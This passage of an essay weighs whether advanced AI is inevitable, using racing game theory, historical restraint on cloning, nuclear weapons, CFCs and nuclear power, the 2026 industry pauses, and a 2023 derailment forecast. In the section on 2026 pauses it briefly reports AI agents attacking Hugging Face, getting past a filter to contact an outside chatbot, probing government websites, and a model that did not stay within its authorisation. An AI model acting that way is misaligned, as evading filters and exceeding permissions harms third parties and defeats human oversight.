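The table leaves out inspection and punishment. Suppose inspectors have probability *p* of catching a developer who races, and the penalty is *F*. Racing against a rival who slows down then yields 4 − *pF* on average, which is less than the 3 from also slowing down whenever *pF* is greater than 1. The same condition makes slowing down better when the rival races. If inspectors catch half of the developers who race, any penalty above 2 gives both developers a reason to slow down. But if automated research has raised the reward for racing against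 a rival who slows down from 4 to 10, the penalty must be above 14.

Developers who can see each other's conduct might not need an outside authority. If they play the game every year, each can slow down until the other races, then race forever after. A developer who cheats then gains 1 in the first year, because it gets 4 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later year, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Cheating leaves a developer worse off if it values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's. But if one year's lead is enough to win permanently, the threat of later punishment is useless, so other developers must detect cheating before the cheater wins.

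In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that cheating would be visible. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he calls this access the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. It wouldn't by itself punish anyone, and it would do nothing about a country that refused to let evaluators in.

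The table also assumes that a developer who races alone wins something worth having. Borretti doubts this, because he thinks people would lose control of superintelligence whoever built it. He argues that China's leaders can understand this as well as America's, and that neither side wants to destroy itself. If both sides believed him, the payoff for racing alone might fall from 4 to 2. Each would then prefer to slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, even without a penalty. This gives people who share Borretti's pessimism an extra reason to think a joint halt is possible, provided they can persuade the people in charge. Optimists who expect the winner to do well don't have this reason.

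The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September 2026 President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto concluded that the slowdown wouldn't happen.

Vinge considers how competition drives rivals to build AI, but rivalry might also hold AI back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that the imminent development of superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who isn't developing it. A government that couldn't catch up would have a motive to sabotage the leader's project.

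### Other ways for AI not to arrive

The events that Chalmers calls defeaters include disaster, disinclination and active prevention. Disinclination means that people could build AI but don't want to. Active prevention means that some people want to build it but others stop them. Only a disaster has to involve anything like a collapse, and Harris considers only disasters. Chalmers concluded that the main obstacles to a singularity would probably involve motivation rather than capacity.

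Harris would reply that people want the benefits of intelligence too badly to give them up. That is true of many people, but 80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. This shows that the public and the industry can want different things, and governments can enforce what the public wants. It isn't evidence that most Americans would give up AI for good, because someone can dislike the speed and still want the benefits.

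AI could also fail to arrive because nobody works out how to make it. Fourteen years after predicting the Singularity, Vinge (2007) imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. In this scenario, large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop buying faster hardware because nobody can write programs that use it well, so manufacturers slow down, though no physical barrier stops them. By 2040, ageing enthusiasts are asking where the Singularity is.

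Civilization survives all of this, at least at first. Vinge described three ways in which history might then continue:

- In "A Return to MADness", countries go back to threatening each other with nuclear weapons and eventually use them.
- In "The Golden Age", a smaller population enjoys a high standard of living and thousands of years of peace.
- In "The Wheel of Time", which he found much more plausible than the Golden Age, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers.

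The wars and disasters in these stories come after AI has failed to appear, so they didn't cause that failure. Vinge still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome if the world avoided catastrophe.

The Age of Failed Dreams looks less likely now than it did in 2007. One of its symptoms was that writing software would remain a job for software engineers. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by January 2026, some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all of their coding to AI. Amodei's company sells AI for coding, but METR's tests also show rapid progress on software tasks. Future projects could still fail in the way Vinge described, but current ones are making use of faster hardware.

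Money could run out even if the software works. If each improvement costs more than the last and customers won't pay more for it, investors will eventually stop funding new models. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that the Nasdaq stock index lost its entire gain for the year in a single week of November 2026. Investment continued, however, and Anthropic raised its record sum on the stock market that same month. If investors did give up, engineers would still have the published methods and would probably have cheaper chips later. A shortage of money could easily put today's AI companies out of business, but it is hard to see how it could stop AI forever.

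A technical limit could also stop advanced AI from being built. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilizations, suggests that technology everywhere may level off at a fairly mundane stage. It cites slowing growth in the Top 500 list of supercomputers as a hint that this is starting on Earth. This is weak evidence because the list is voluntary and the owners of many large AI data centres don't enter them. The paper is surely right that progress has some limit, but that limit could be far above the level of a human brain.

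Whether progress leads to superhuman machines also depends on how its pace changes, although Harris says that any rate will get us there. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the assumptions behind long-term forecasts, points out that progress might compound, slow down, or alternate between the two. Suppose that people are ten equal steps away from human-level AI and that the next step takes ten years. If every step takes ten years, they will finish in a century. If every step takes twice as long as the one before, they will need more than 10,000 years. If instead each advance is half the size of the one before, their total progress will never reach two full steps. Computers would then get better every year without ever becoming as intelligent as people, a possibility that neither of Harris's doors covers.

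### Never, not for decades, and not by these companies

Borretti thinks the word "inevitable" is misleading because it covers the whole future. Human extinction is also inevitable on a long enough timescale, but that is no reason to hasten it. He proposes replacing "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. The claim that superintelligence is 10-inevitable can be tested, and Borretti thinks it is false.

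Harris's claim is about AI never being built, so even a fifty-year halt wouldn't refute it. Suppose a worldwide halt has a 10% chance of breaking down each decade. It then has a 73% chance of lasting thirty years, a 35% chance of lasting a century, and about a 0.5% chance of lasting five hundred years. On these made-up numbers, the halt will almost certainly fail eventually, as Harris would predict, but it is quite likely to outlast the careers of everyone now running an AI company. A permanent halt is more likely if the chance of a breakdown falls over time, for example because people get used to the ban.

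If a halt has to prevent AI forever to count as stopping it, a collapse should have to as well, and most collapses would also only delay AI. If a delay of several decades is enough, several things besides a collapse could cause one.

Most proposals to stop AI development ask for a long pause rather than a permanent ban, but some include both. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safety rules are in place. Harris's argument applies to the ban but not the pause, since a future Congress could repeal the ban and other countries might never pass one.

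Saying that the present companies won't build advanced AI is also different from saying that no one will. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. If he is right, one company stopping would change who builds AI but barely delay it. This is a reasonable argument against a company stopping alone, though it ignores any effect on what other companies do. It doesn't apply to a rule that binds all of them.

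### Who calls it inevitable

People in the industry often say that AI can't be stopped when they mean that it shouldn't be. In "V. Parting Thoughts" of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the United States "can't simply 'pause'" because liberty would not survive if China's leader, Xi Jinping, got AGI first. That is a reason to fear the results of a pause, but not a reason to think the United States couldn't carry one out.

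In his January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, "or even substantially slowing" it, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor, or even once they learned to control fire. He also argued that if companies in every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

Eight months later, in September, he called for a slowdown, writing that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view. In January he thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, so another year or two could double the wait, which sounds like a substantial slowdown.

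Amodei's reasons for changing his mind were mostly about whether slowing down was a good idea. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, and models had become advanced enough for safety researchers to learn a lot from them. None of this made China easier to negotiate with, but it did make the leaders of rival American companies, whose unwillingness had been a large part of the obstacle, more willing to slow down. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei's call to slow down and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported it, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public.

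By the end of November Amodei accepted a slowdown but still called a pause infeasible. A small slowdown is easier to sustain than a pause, because companies sacrifice less and have less reason to cheat. But the outside evaluators who would verify a slowdown could also help verify a pause, so his own proposals make a pause more feasible. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks slowing down isn't enough. He compares it to driving more slowly through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the sensible thing is to stop the car.

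Alexandr Wang, who is in charge of AI at Meta, appeared to reject inevitability on 22 November 2026. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he criticized a "lazy" belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to make it safe. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

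Yet Wang's first post also announced that "superintelligence is arriving". He seems to think people can avoid handing society over to AI, but not superintelligence itself. *The Future is for Everyone*, published by his employer, Meta, expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years and asks who will have access to it. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so.

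Outside the industry, people reject inevitability more directly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He thinks new technologies go where the money is, and that regulation can change where the money is, which in terms of the game means changing the payoffs. This is a good reply to anyone who treats competition as a law of nature, though it depends on governments acting and being able to regulate every serious competitor.

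### Can the belief make itself true?

Whether a belief in inevitability can fulfil itself depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the belief makes no difference, because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. But if racing alone is worth only 2, as Borretti hopes, each developer does better by slowing down if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will too, and otherwise by racing. Two developers who both think the race is unstoppable will then race and prove themselves right, even though they could have slowed down if they had trusted each other.

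Borretti describes how this might work. An executive who thinks superintelligence is inevitable decides that her company had better build it first. A national security official decides that his country must win the race. A safety researcher looks for ways to make superintelligence go well and never considers campaigning against it. Each of them makes superintelligence more likely. Zvi similarly argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence induces others to race. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks a leading company can also pull its rivals towards better safety practices. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is some evidence for that, although admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than halting its research.

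The belief that AI is inevitable could also be a result of the race to build it. Goertzel, an AI researcher who is optimistic about AGI, argues in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that people tell themselves flattering stories to hide conflicts between their own interests and everyone else's. Inevitability would be a convenient story for someone who is getting rich from AI and worries that it is dangerous, since it implies that refusing to build it would achieve nothing. If people believe it for this reason, talking them out of it might not change what they do.

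Money alone might keep the race going. Karpf notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion, and investors don't need to think AI is inevitable to want a share of that. Engineers also improved computers for decades before most people had heard of superintelligence. So people probably don't need to believe advanced AI is inevitable to build it, but the belief can still discourage the coordination that would stop them. In January Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". His claim in the same essay that AI's creation was probably inevitable could also be self-fulfilling if governments believe it and so don't try to stop AI.

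## Has a valuable technology been held back without social breakdown?

Societies have held back valuable technologies several times without collapsing. Governments have kept human cloning out of fertility clinics, stopped most countries from getting nuclear weapons and taken ozone-destroying chemicals out of refrigerators. In the United States, regulators and protesters helped stop the growth of nuclear power. These cases show that people don't always build whatever is useful. They are weaker evidence about AI, which could be worth far more than any of these technologies and which companies can sell at every stage of development.

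### How often do people hold back?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people are much choosier about technology than those who see it as inevitable suppose. Most possible machines, such as one that spreads caviar on roads, are useless, so nobody builds them. But people also hold back technologies that would be worth a lot. Grace's list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic manipulation of humans. She also says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

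Grace puts the most dangerous kinds of AI in the same category as the caviar machine. If a system would probably kill its owner, the owner has no reason to want it. She compares this to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty or police force because they know it is bad to eat. But people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A developer who thinks the danger is tiny, as the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting experiment did, has little reason to stop.

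AI Impacts, the group that surveyed AI researchers, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three cases that Jeffrey Heninger investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering could limit global warming by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has effectively prevented research. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved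 several vaccines.

These benefits are huge, but AI Impacts admits it is unclear who would have received the money. A country that cooled the planet couldn't charge everyone else for it, and a drug company wouldn't necessarily have sold more vaccine by finishing a month sooner. An AI company charges its customers directly, so it has more to lose by holding back.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need further investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, mentions radioactive "death dust", a weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. It also mentions the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on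 Hiroshima. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that countries built and forget those that were only planned.

He is probably right about that, but people stop for many reasons. Engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft partly because of the cost, and a bomb that could destroy a continent has no obvious military use. To count against the claim that only collapse would stop advanced AI, a case must involve a technology that people wanted and could have built but chose not to.

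*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate about pausing AI, argues that because governments don't pause most new technologies, the burden of proof should lie with people who want to pause this one. But most new technologies don't frighten people, so it is more useful to look at what happened to the ones that did.

### Human cloning

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult sheep's cell. Dozens of countries later banned cloning babies, and the Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature in 1998. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005. The United States has never passed a federal ban, though the FDA claims the power to stop human cloning and some states have their own laws.

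Almost thirty years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Clonaid, a company linked to a UFO religion, claimed in 2002 to have produced one but never offered proof. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by the same basic method used for Dolly, so a laboratory could probably clone a person if it were willing to cause many miscarriages and sick babies.

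Society has lost little from the bans. Few people want a clone, and most couples who can't conceive have alternatives, such as donor eggs or sperm. Some countries also forbid scientists to clone embryos for medical research, which is a more serious loss.

Grace's example of genetic manipulation is a better test, because the technology might make a country more competitive. She notes that countries have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. But a government that wanted cleverer citizens would have to wait twenty years for them to grow up, whereas an AI company can sell a new model within months of training it.

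Cloning also shows that a moratorium can become permanent. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) distinguishes moratoriums that governments or scientists soon lifted from those that became indefinite bans. In 1974, biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules. The bans on human cloning have no end in sight.

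### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which were abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The main restraint on the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any, and inspectors check that they don't divert material from civilian reactors. In return they got access to nuclear energy and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Alliances and force also helped. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in 2025 it and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In a discussion of *Nukes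 have x-risk but humans couldn’t help but build them*, one participant cites the American and Israeli prohibition on an Iranian bomb as one that works.

But the treaty did more to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons than the number of weapons. The world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it before testing a bomb. Enforcement can also be extremely expensive, even though inspections are cheap. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they wrongly believed it was hiding weapons of mass destruction.

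In the 2023 debate, people drew opposite lessons from this history. David Manheim, whose essay *What's in a Pause?* framed the debate, commented on Barnett's essay. He compared a moratorium on dangerous AI to a ban on nuclear tests that still lets laboratories learn how to build better power plants. Manheim thinks people can build safe systems without unrestricted AI, just as they can get the benefits of nuclear power without testing bombs.

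Another commenter asked what would have happened if the United States had decided in 1943 that nuclear weapons were too destructive to build. The commenter answered that the Soviet Union would presumably have built them with stolen information, and America would have been the one under threat. This applies Vinge's argument from competition to nuclear weapons.

The second argument has a problem with its history. Soviet spies stole much of their information from the American project, and they would have had far less to steal if America had cancelled it in 1943. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and would probably have needed longer without that help. Still, physicists in several countries knew that a bomb might be possible, so America could have delayed the bomb by stopping alone, but probably not prevented it.

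Manheim's analogy has a different weakness. A bomb test is easy to tell from a power station, but a single training run could produce a model that is better at both medical research and hacking. The 1963 test ban also didn't end the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) argues that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than it can prevent the invention's spread, since a country that copies a technology already has a design and knows that it works. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, came a quarter of a century after Hiroshima. Nobody has yet built advanced AI, which should make it easier to stop than a technology that already exists, though researchers have already published many of the methods they would use to build it.

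### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

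The Montreal Protocol began with modest cuts, which governments later turned into a ban. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses by 1996, and poorer countries had until 2010. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members and set up a fund to help poorer members switch. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

The ban has worked almost completely. The largest known violation began around 2013, when factories resumed making CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals. Scientists noticed because the amount in the air stopped falling as fast as expected, and they traced a large part of the new emissions to eastern China. Emissions dropped again within a few years, and scientists still expect most of the ozone layer to recover by the middle of the century.

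AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs as a plausible case of people giving up a technology despite incentives to keep using it, but the group has not investigated the case. The incentives were weaker than they look, because companies found substitutes that let people keep their refrigerators, and DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to make money selling those substitutes. A ban on advanced AI would require as little sacrifice only if safer software, such as programs that only design drugs, could do most of the same work.

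### Nuclear power in the United States

The United States has never banned nuclear power nationwide. Barnett points out that building new plants is nominally legal, yet capacity has been essentially flat since 1990. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. At first, every doubling of capacity reduced the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, as usually happens with new technologies. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition slowed construction. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely, so restricting the technology's use also held back its development.

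AI Impacts suggests that regulators can resist such large benefits because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but not for rejecting something good. But regulation wasn't the only reason for the standstill. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, high interest rates made large projects expensive, and natural gas later became very cheap. Some of the plants America didn't build would have been bad investments under any rules.

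AI Impacts estimates that turning away from nuclear power has cost some countries billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. The United States bore some of these losses without anything like a social breakdown. It kept its existing reactors, which still supply nearly a fifth of its electricity, and also burned coal and gas. Other countries, including France and China, went on building reactors, so the restraint was never worldwide. It may also be ending, since in 2024 Microsoft agreed to help supply its data centres with electricity from a reactor due to reopen at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident.

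Barnett thinks AI could be regulated like American nuclear power, under rules so strict that they amount to a ban. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He thinks such a pause would probably do more harm than good, so his estimate isn't wishful thinking.

### How AI compares

The table gives a rough comparison of AI with the four cases. Many of the entries are judgements that a reasonable person could dispute.

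| | Human cloning | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | US nuclear power | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic value** | Small | Small | Moderate, with good substitutes | Large, with substitutes | Potentially enormous |
| **Military value** | Almost none | Very large | Almost none | Small | Potentially very large |
| **Visibility** | Low until a birth | High for tests, lower for preparations | High, through air samples | Very high | High for big data centres, low for research |
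| **Number of actors** | Many clinics and laboratories | A few dozen capable countries | A limited number of producers, but millions of users | Dozens of power companies | A few companies now, probably more later |
| **Does one violation defeat the purpose?** | No | Usually not | No | No | Possibly |

None of the four technologies combines great economic value with great military value. Only nuclear weapons have great military value, and most countries that built them have kept them. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a project took a long time and earned nothing along the way. An unfinished nuclear weapon leaves a country with nothing to sell, whereas AI companies earn billions of dollars from models that fall short of advanced AI.

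Fear of the technology itself can weaken a military rivalry, as Borretti hopes it will with AI. Grace reaches the same result in a simple game in which building AI has a 50% chance of destroying everyone. Nuclear weapons were different because a country could build them without much risk of destroying itself by accident.

AI is harder to detect than most of the other technologies. AI Impacts notes that the construction of a nuclear power plant soon becomes obvious, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) reports a conversation in which antra, a contributor to the AI group Anima Labs, adds that a country can profit from a hidden AI every day, whereas it must reveal a weapon of mass destruction to frighten anybody with it. antra expects any regulation of the training of new AIs to last at most three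 or four years before somebody breaks it. That estimate comes from an informal chat, and a violation wouldn't necessarily lead to advanced AI. But the worry about cheating is reasonable, since the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against it.

AI is easier to restrain than cloning because only a few companies are at the frontier, while hundreds of laboratories could attempt cloning. But AI Impacts thinks scientists have the most influence when a technology is young, and AI is no longer young. Even a strong taboo can break quickly. In 2006, the editor of a major climate journal defied the taboo against geoengineering research, and the number of papers on the subject then rose more than twentyfold in two years.

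The last row of the table may matter most. Two nuclear power plants produce about twice as much waste as one, and a small illegal supply of CFCs does a small amount of damage. A single AI system might endanger the whole world, so AI Impacts warns that regulation as successful as that of nuclear power might not be enough. Suppose that fifty groups could build advanced AI and a ban gives each of them only a 2% chance of doing so undetected. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

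1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

A ban that stopped 98% of CFC production would be a major success, whereas an equally effective ban on AI might delay it for a long time but would probably not stop it. Past restraint is therefore better evidence that people can delay advanced AI for decades than that they can prevent it forever.

### The companies that stopped in 2026

Leading AI companies paused some of their own work several times in 2026, mostly after their models had behaved dangerously. These pauses were small tests of whether a developer can stop doing something profitable. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that he confirmed a pause in training. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week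 pause in some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scores well.

OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting it, OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

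Anthropic's pause was narrower. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. It continued other training and kept releasing products. Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the company launched that model on 22 September.

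OpenAI's September pause was much broader. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and all use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming training and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

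A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Shelving a release costs sales, but it doesn't stop the company from developing a stronger model. Anthropic's six-week delay at the end of November went further in one respect, because it postponed training a new model before anyone knew how that model would behave.

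Not all of OpenAI's competitors stopped when it did. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Frontier AI can therefore keep advancing even if one company keeps its promise to pause.

The pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work for weeks and survive. Anthropic's restrictions over the summer didn't prevent its record stock market debut in November. In one way, stopping alone is harder than joining a global halt, because the company falls behind its rivals. But the companies paused mainly to fix problems with their own models. They expected to resume, and they could keep selling their older products in the meantime.

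OpenAI could also restart easily in August because it needed nobody else's permission. A government pause may be much harder to end. Barnett gives the example of Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then made it part of a plan to close all its reactors. A global halt would need some of that durability, and it would have to bind companies that didn't want to stop, whereas the pauses of 2026 were all voluntary.

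## How likely is a war, pandemic or depression to derail AI, and for how long?

Harris was thinking of events like nuclear war when he described what could stop AI, but a much smaller disaster could delay it. Two forecasters' estimates from 2023 imply about a 40% chance that a war, pandemic or depression would delay AI that meets a very demanding standard until after 2043. Most of the delays they described would last years, though, and even a true collapse would probably delay AI by centuries rather than prevent it.

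### Ten things that had to go right

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance at 0.4%. They were answering a contest question from Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI a 10% to 45% chance of arriving by 2043. One author worked on AI at the drug company GSK and the other at OpenAI, and both expected astonishing progress. Their estimate is low mainly because they were forecasting something very hard to achieve.

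They used "transformative AGI" to mean AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks, for about the cost of a human worker or less. They set the limit at $25 an hour, including computing, a share of the training costs and a robot body if the job needs one. The AI also had to be in use on a large scale by 2043. A machine that could do any scientist's thinking for $1,000 an hour would be advanced AI, but too expensive to count as transformative AGI.

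They listed ten things that all had to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. They later repeated the exercise for 2100.

| | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% | no longer an obstacle |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| People build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
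| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| **All the technical and industrial steps** | **1.1%** | **57%** |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| **No derailment** | **38%** | **72%** |
| **Transformative AGI** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

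The forecast for 2043 multiplies two groups of numbers:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ 1.1%

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 38%

1.1% × 38% ≈ 0.4%

The technical steps account for most of the pessimism. Even with no wars, pandemics, depressions or bans, the chance would be only 1.1%. The lowest estimate, 16% for running costs, comes from comparing computers with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and they expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within fifteen years. Software might make up the rest if AI needed much less computation than a brain does.

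The chance that no war, pandemic or depression derails transformative AGI is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one does. "Derail" here means to delay it past the 2043 deadline. The two forecasters thought that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive in the last five years before then, so a delay of a few years might be enough, even if the disaster destroyed no cities.

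### Where the 40% comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would cause a long enough delay at 75%. Multiplying these gives their 30% risk of derailment by war. Most of it came from the possibility that China would invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Six superforecasters had given a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. If the risk stays the same in each five-year period, the chance over fifteen years is

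1 − 0.86³ ≈ 36%.

That figure may be too high for this purpose, because a naval clash that killed 100 people could leave every chip factory in Taiwan running. The 75% partly allows for limited wars, but a forecast of an invasion or a long blockade would have been more useful than a forecast of 100 deaths.

The forecasters also thought progress in AI would itself make war more likely. If Russia's leaders learned that an American company was about to replace most human workers with cheap machines, they might expect to lose their export markets and military standing, and attack while they still could. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly suggests that Chinese leaders who believed the United States was close to a breakthrough could look for ways to slow it down. They might well choose spying or sabotage over war.

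The forecasters started from an estimate that a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu has about a 1% chance of occurring each year, or 18% over twenty years. They thought most such pandemics would come too late, or people would recover too quickly, for AI to miss the deadline, so they put the risk of derailment by a natural pandemic at 5%. They added another 5% for engineered pandemics, partly because better AI might help someone design a dangerous virus.

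Covid suggests that AI research can survive a fairly bad pandemic. It killed millions of people and contributed to a chip shortage that lasted for years, yet OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. A disease that killed a large share of engineers or made it unsafe to run a factory could disrupt AI research much more.

The estimate for depressions has the least evidence behind it. In the Great Depression, American patent applications fell by more than 40%, and they didn't return to their earlier peak until the 1960s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted this as the only depression in about 200 years to have slowed technology, which implies a 10% chance of another in twenty years. They guessed that half of such depressions would delay AI for long enough, so they put the chance of such a delay at 5%. One event can't support a precise estimate, and they point out that people still invented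 a lot in the 1930s. A crash in AI investment could also delay AI without a general depression.

### How a disaster would delay AI

Developers need chips, electricity and money to train and run AI models. A war could cut off all three, but chips are the easiest to lose and among the hardest to replace.

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips and usually pay the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, to make them. In 2019, Taiwan had 92% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity. According to bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* (2025), TSMC accounted for more than 90% of the most advanced chips in June 2025. The article's figure of over 60% for TSMC's share of all chip manufacturing capacity better fits its share of contract manufacturing, since Samsung, Intel and others have large factories of their own.

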